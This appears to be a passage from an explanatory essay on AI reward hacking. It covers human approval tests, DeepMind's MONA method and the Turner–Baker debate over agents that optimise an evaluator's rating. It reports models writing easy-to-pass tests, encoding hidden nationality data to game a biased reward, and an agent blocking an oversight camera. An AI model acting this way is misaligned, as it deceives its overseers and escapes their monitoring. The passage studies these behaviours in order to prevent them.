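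Leaving approval out of the search takes a lot of the engineer's time. If she would approve one design in 10,000 and spends ten minutes reviewing each, she will need about 1,700 hours to find one. One participant in the 2019 discussion proposed a compromise in which a model of the engineer screens the designs and she reviews only those it rates highly enough.

Whether this preserves the test depends on how the company uses the screen. Suppose that out of every 10,000 designs, 100 are good rockets and 10 are bad ones that would win her approval. Without a screen, she looks at about 91 designs before she approves one, which has a 9% chance of being bad. A screen that predicts her verdicts perfectly saves her nearly all of this work without changing that 9%. It does no harm because it removes designs without influencing which ones the search produces.

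Two changes would make the compromise harmful. First, the company could raise the threshold until only the top 20 designs pass. If the ten bad designs are the most persuasive, half of the designs she sees will then be bad. Second, the search could receive the screen's scores and use them to improve its designs, in which case the compromise becomes Garrabrant's procedure B.

The same participant noted that the specification is strong evidence of what people will approve, because the same people wrote it. A search that satisfies the specification therefore already selects for approval to some degree, so the final review is never fully independent.

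The test also gives less protection the more often it is used. Suppose the search produces only bad designs and the engineer wrongly approves 2% of them. If the company keeps submitting designs until she approves one, the chance that she has done so by the 35th is about even. The chance is this high even if the company learns nothing from her rejections, and in practice it will revise the search after each one.

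How much those revisions matter depends on how much she tells the company. Suppose any search planned in advance has a chance of at most δ of producing a bad design that she would approve. If she answers only yes or no, and the company revises the search by a fixed rule after each rejection, each round has only one possible search, so the chance that she approves a bad design over k rounds is at most kδ. For ten rounds and δ = 1 in 10,000, that limit is 0.1%. If she gives marks out of ten, her marks could lead to any of more than a billion searches over ten rounds, and the same argument gives no useful limit.

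So a terse reviewer preserves the test for longer. But her detailed comments would help the company correct a bad specification, and without them every revision is close to a guess. A company with several qualified reviewers could have some advise on the design and reserve others for the final verdict. The reserved reviewers may still share the advisers' weaknesses, and could then wrongly approve a design shaped by the advice.

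### Rewarding one step at a time

Some exploits need several steps, and the early ones earn nothing by themselves. Ordinary reinforcement learning can still teach them, because it credits each action with all the reward that follows. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose to cut this link in *MONA*, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary training, the action at step t gets credit for

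$$G_t=r_t+r_{t+1}+r_{t+2}+\dots$$

Under MONA it gets credit for

$$r_t+A(s_t,a_t)$$

where A is an overseer's judgement of how useful action a will be later, given the situation s at that step. The overseer gives this judgement without seeing how things turn out. The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work. If an early step would help only by setting up an exploit that the overseer hasn't foreseen, training has no reason to reinforce it.

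The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings.

- A language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns a reward for passing the tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass.
- A language model first summarises a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from its summary. The reward favours decisions biased by nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the missing information in the way it wrote the summary.
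- An agent in a small grid world earns a reward for each box it pushes into a hole. The designer wants only one box moved, and a camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera's view first and then move more boxes.

MONA prevented the exploit in all three environments, although the training process was given no information about what the exploit was. The first two are more informative because language models discovered the strategies, but each has only two steps. The grid world has longer sequences, but it uses a simple agent and an approval signal that the researchers constructed.

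MONA gives up some of the measured reward by design. The agent that leaves the camera alone moves one box and scores less than the agent that blocks the camera. In these settings the lost reward came from exploits, so losing it did no harm. In other settings, the lost reward could include real achievements. A chess program trained this way wouldn't learn to sacrifice a piece for an advantage ten moves later unless its overseer already approved of the sacrifice. MONA discourages good moves that the overseer doesn't understand along with the first steps of exploits, because the two look the same in the training signal.

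MONA also does not prevent single-step exploits. Its approval term is still a proxy, so a rocket drawing that contains a message to the overseer can earn approval immediately. MONA reduces the number of ways to exploit the overseer, but makes the result depend more on the overseer's judgement of each step.

### Agents that don't look for the highest rating

In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, and Garrett Baker argued for a more radical change, which is to avoid building any agent that aims to find the plans an evaluator rates highest. Such an agent is looking for the evaluator's errors, whether the evaluator is a person, a simulation of a person or a formula in the agent's own program. They expected the agent to find those errors if it is very capable and has many plans to choose from. Their evidence was that the problem seems just as hard for simple goals, such as making diamonds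 or petting dogs, as for human values, which suggested to them that the difficulty comes from the design rather than the goal.

Two children illustrate the alternative. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard, and the other wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. As the first child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve the gym teacher, because she has a crush on him, so the child spends more time near the gym teacher. With enough intelligence, he would look for words that make her give anything the highest possible rating. The second child may know about the same weaknesses, but exploiting them wouldn't help him work hard.

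The argument is about the finished agent's goal. Turner and Baker don't object to using an evaluator during training, as long as the agent ends up pursuing the diamonds rather than a high evaluation.

Turner's follow-up, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, argues that such an agent could get by with imperfect values. He describes a value as a collection of habits that influence decisions in certain situations. Someone who likes sweets has thousands of these habits, and removing one, such as salivating at the word "candy", wouldn't stop them liking sweets. The habits guide the person's search for plans, but the person doesn't search for the plan that triggers them most strongly. A capable agent can also reason about its own thinking. If it wants diamonds, it can predict that searching for the plan that most strongly activates its own diamond-detecting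 circuits would yield few diamonds, so it will search differently.

### Can useful planning do without the search?

One commenter replied that this amounts to telling people not to build systems that search for high-scoring plans, which would be fine if planning turned out to be of little use or if everyone could be persuaded to avoid it. Otherwise, someone still has to work out how to get the benefits of planning safely. Another commenter, Wei Dai, added that an AI system that doesn't pick the best plan it can find would lose to a rival that does.

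Turner answered that he wasn't rejecting planning. He considered exhaustive search wasteful as well as dangerous, because the agent has to work to protect its evaluator from its own search. He said an efficient planner would ignore most possible plans, and that he usually considers at most three.

Best-of-n supports this somewhat, because the expected harm from the best of three plans is at most three times that from a random plan. Dai then objected that people consider few plans each, yet regularly talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. A system as capable as a whole society might have to do as much thinking as one. If it makes ten billion decisions and considers three plans for each, a self-deceiving plan that comes up once in a billion plans will come up about 30 times. Turner replied that most such cases involve other people who set out to deceive. Dai thought that many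 began with sincere attempts to answer hard questions, and Turner said this raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are.

Other participants argued about whether generating plausible plans and preferring the better ones differs from maximising a score. One pointed out that sampling from a tilted distribution is also a kind of maximisation, because that distribution maximises the expected score minus a KL penalty. Another gave an example where the two differ. If GPT-3 writes five essays praising a company and a program picks the most positive, the result will probably be readable. If the program instead searches all possible 600-token texts for the best combination of positive tone and probability under GPT-3, it may well return the word "good" 600 times.

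Both are right, because optimising with a KL penalty selects the best distribution over plans, while searching all possible texts selects the single best plan. Readable essays can be common as a group even if each one is less probable than the repeated word, and their number makes sampling more likely to produce one but doesn't help a search for the single best text. This supports Turner's claim that how an agent searches matters, though a strongly tilted distribution can also concentrate on very few plans.

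Rohin Shah raised the most damaging objection. Turner had sketched a program for his diamond-seeking agent that starts with an empty plan, proposes changes, and keeps those that its diamond evaluator rates higher. This looked to Shah like a search for the plans its evaluator rates highest, and he asked for a definition of such a search that would exclude Turner's program. Turner tried several and admitted that none was sufficient.

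Turner's best answer was that the two agents would think of different plans. An agent rewarded for high evaluations would learn to come up with plans such as studying the evaluator's code. An agent rewarded for diamonds would learn to come up with plans for making diamonds, so it would encounter its evaluator's errors only by accident. Shah accepted that such differences could exist, but replied that the safety then comes from the training history, which Turner's argument had largely left out. He asked how one would instil the intended value in the first place. He also suggested that a good evaluator could itself reject plans likely to deceive it, such as those that make the agent much more capable without improving the evaluator to match. He claimed only that it was unclear which design would be easier to make safe.

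Turner's most useful point seems to be that an evaluator used in training only has to be right about the situations that come up during training, whereas one that guides an exhaustive search has to be right about every possible plan. His critic answered that errors will come up in training too. If the trainers sometimes reward the agent for cubic zirconia, an imitation of diamond, the agent may end up valuing something slightly different from diamonds.

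The exploits that Lyu and colleagues planted spread only after the policy had produced them and the judge had rewarded them, which agrees with Turner's weaker requirement. But a few hundred rewards were enough to make them spread, so trainers would have to catch such errors early.
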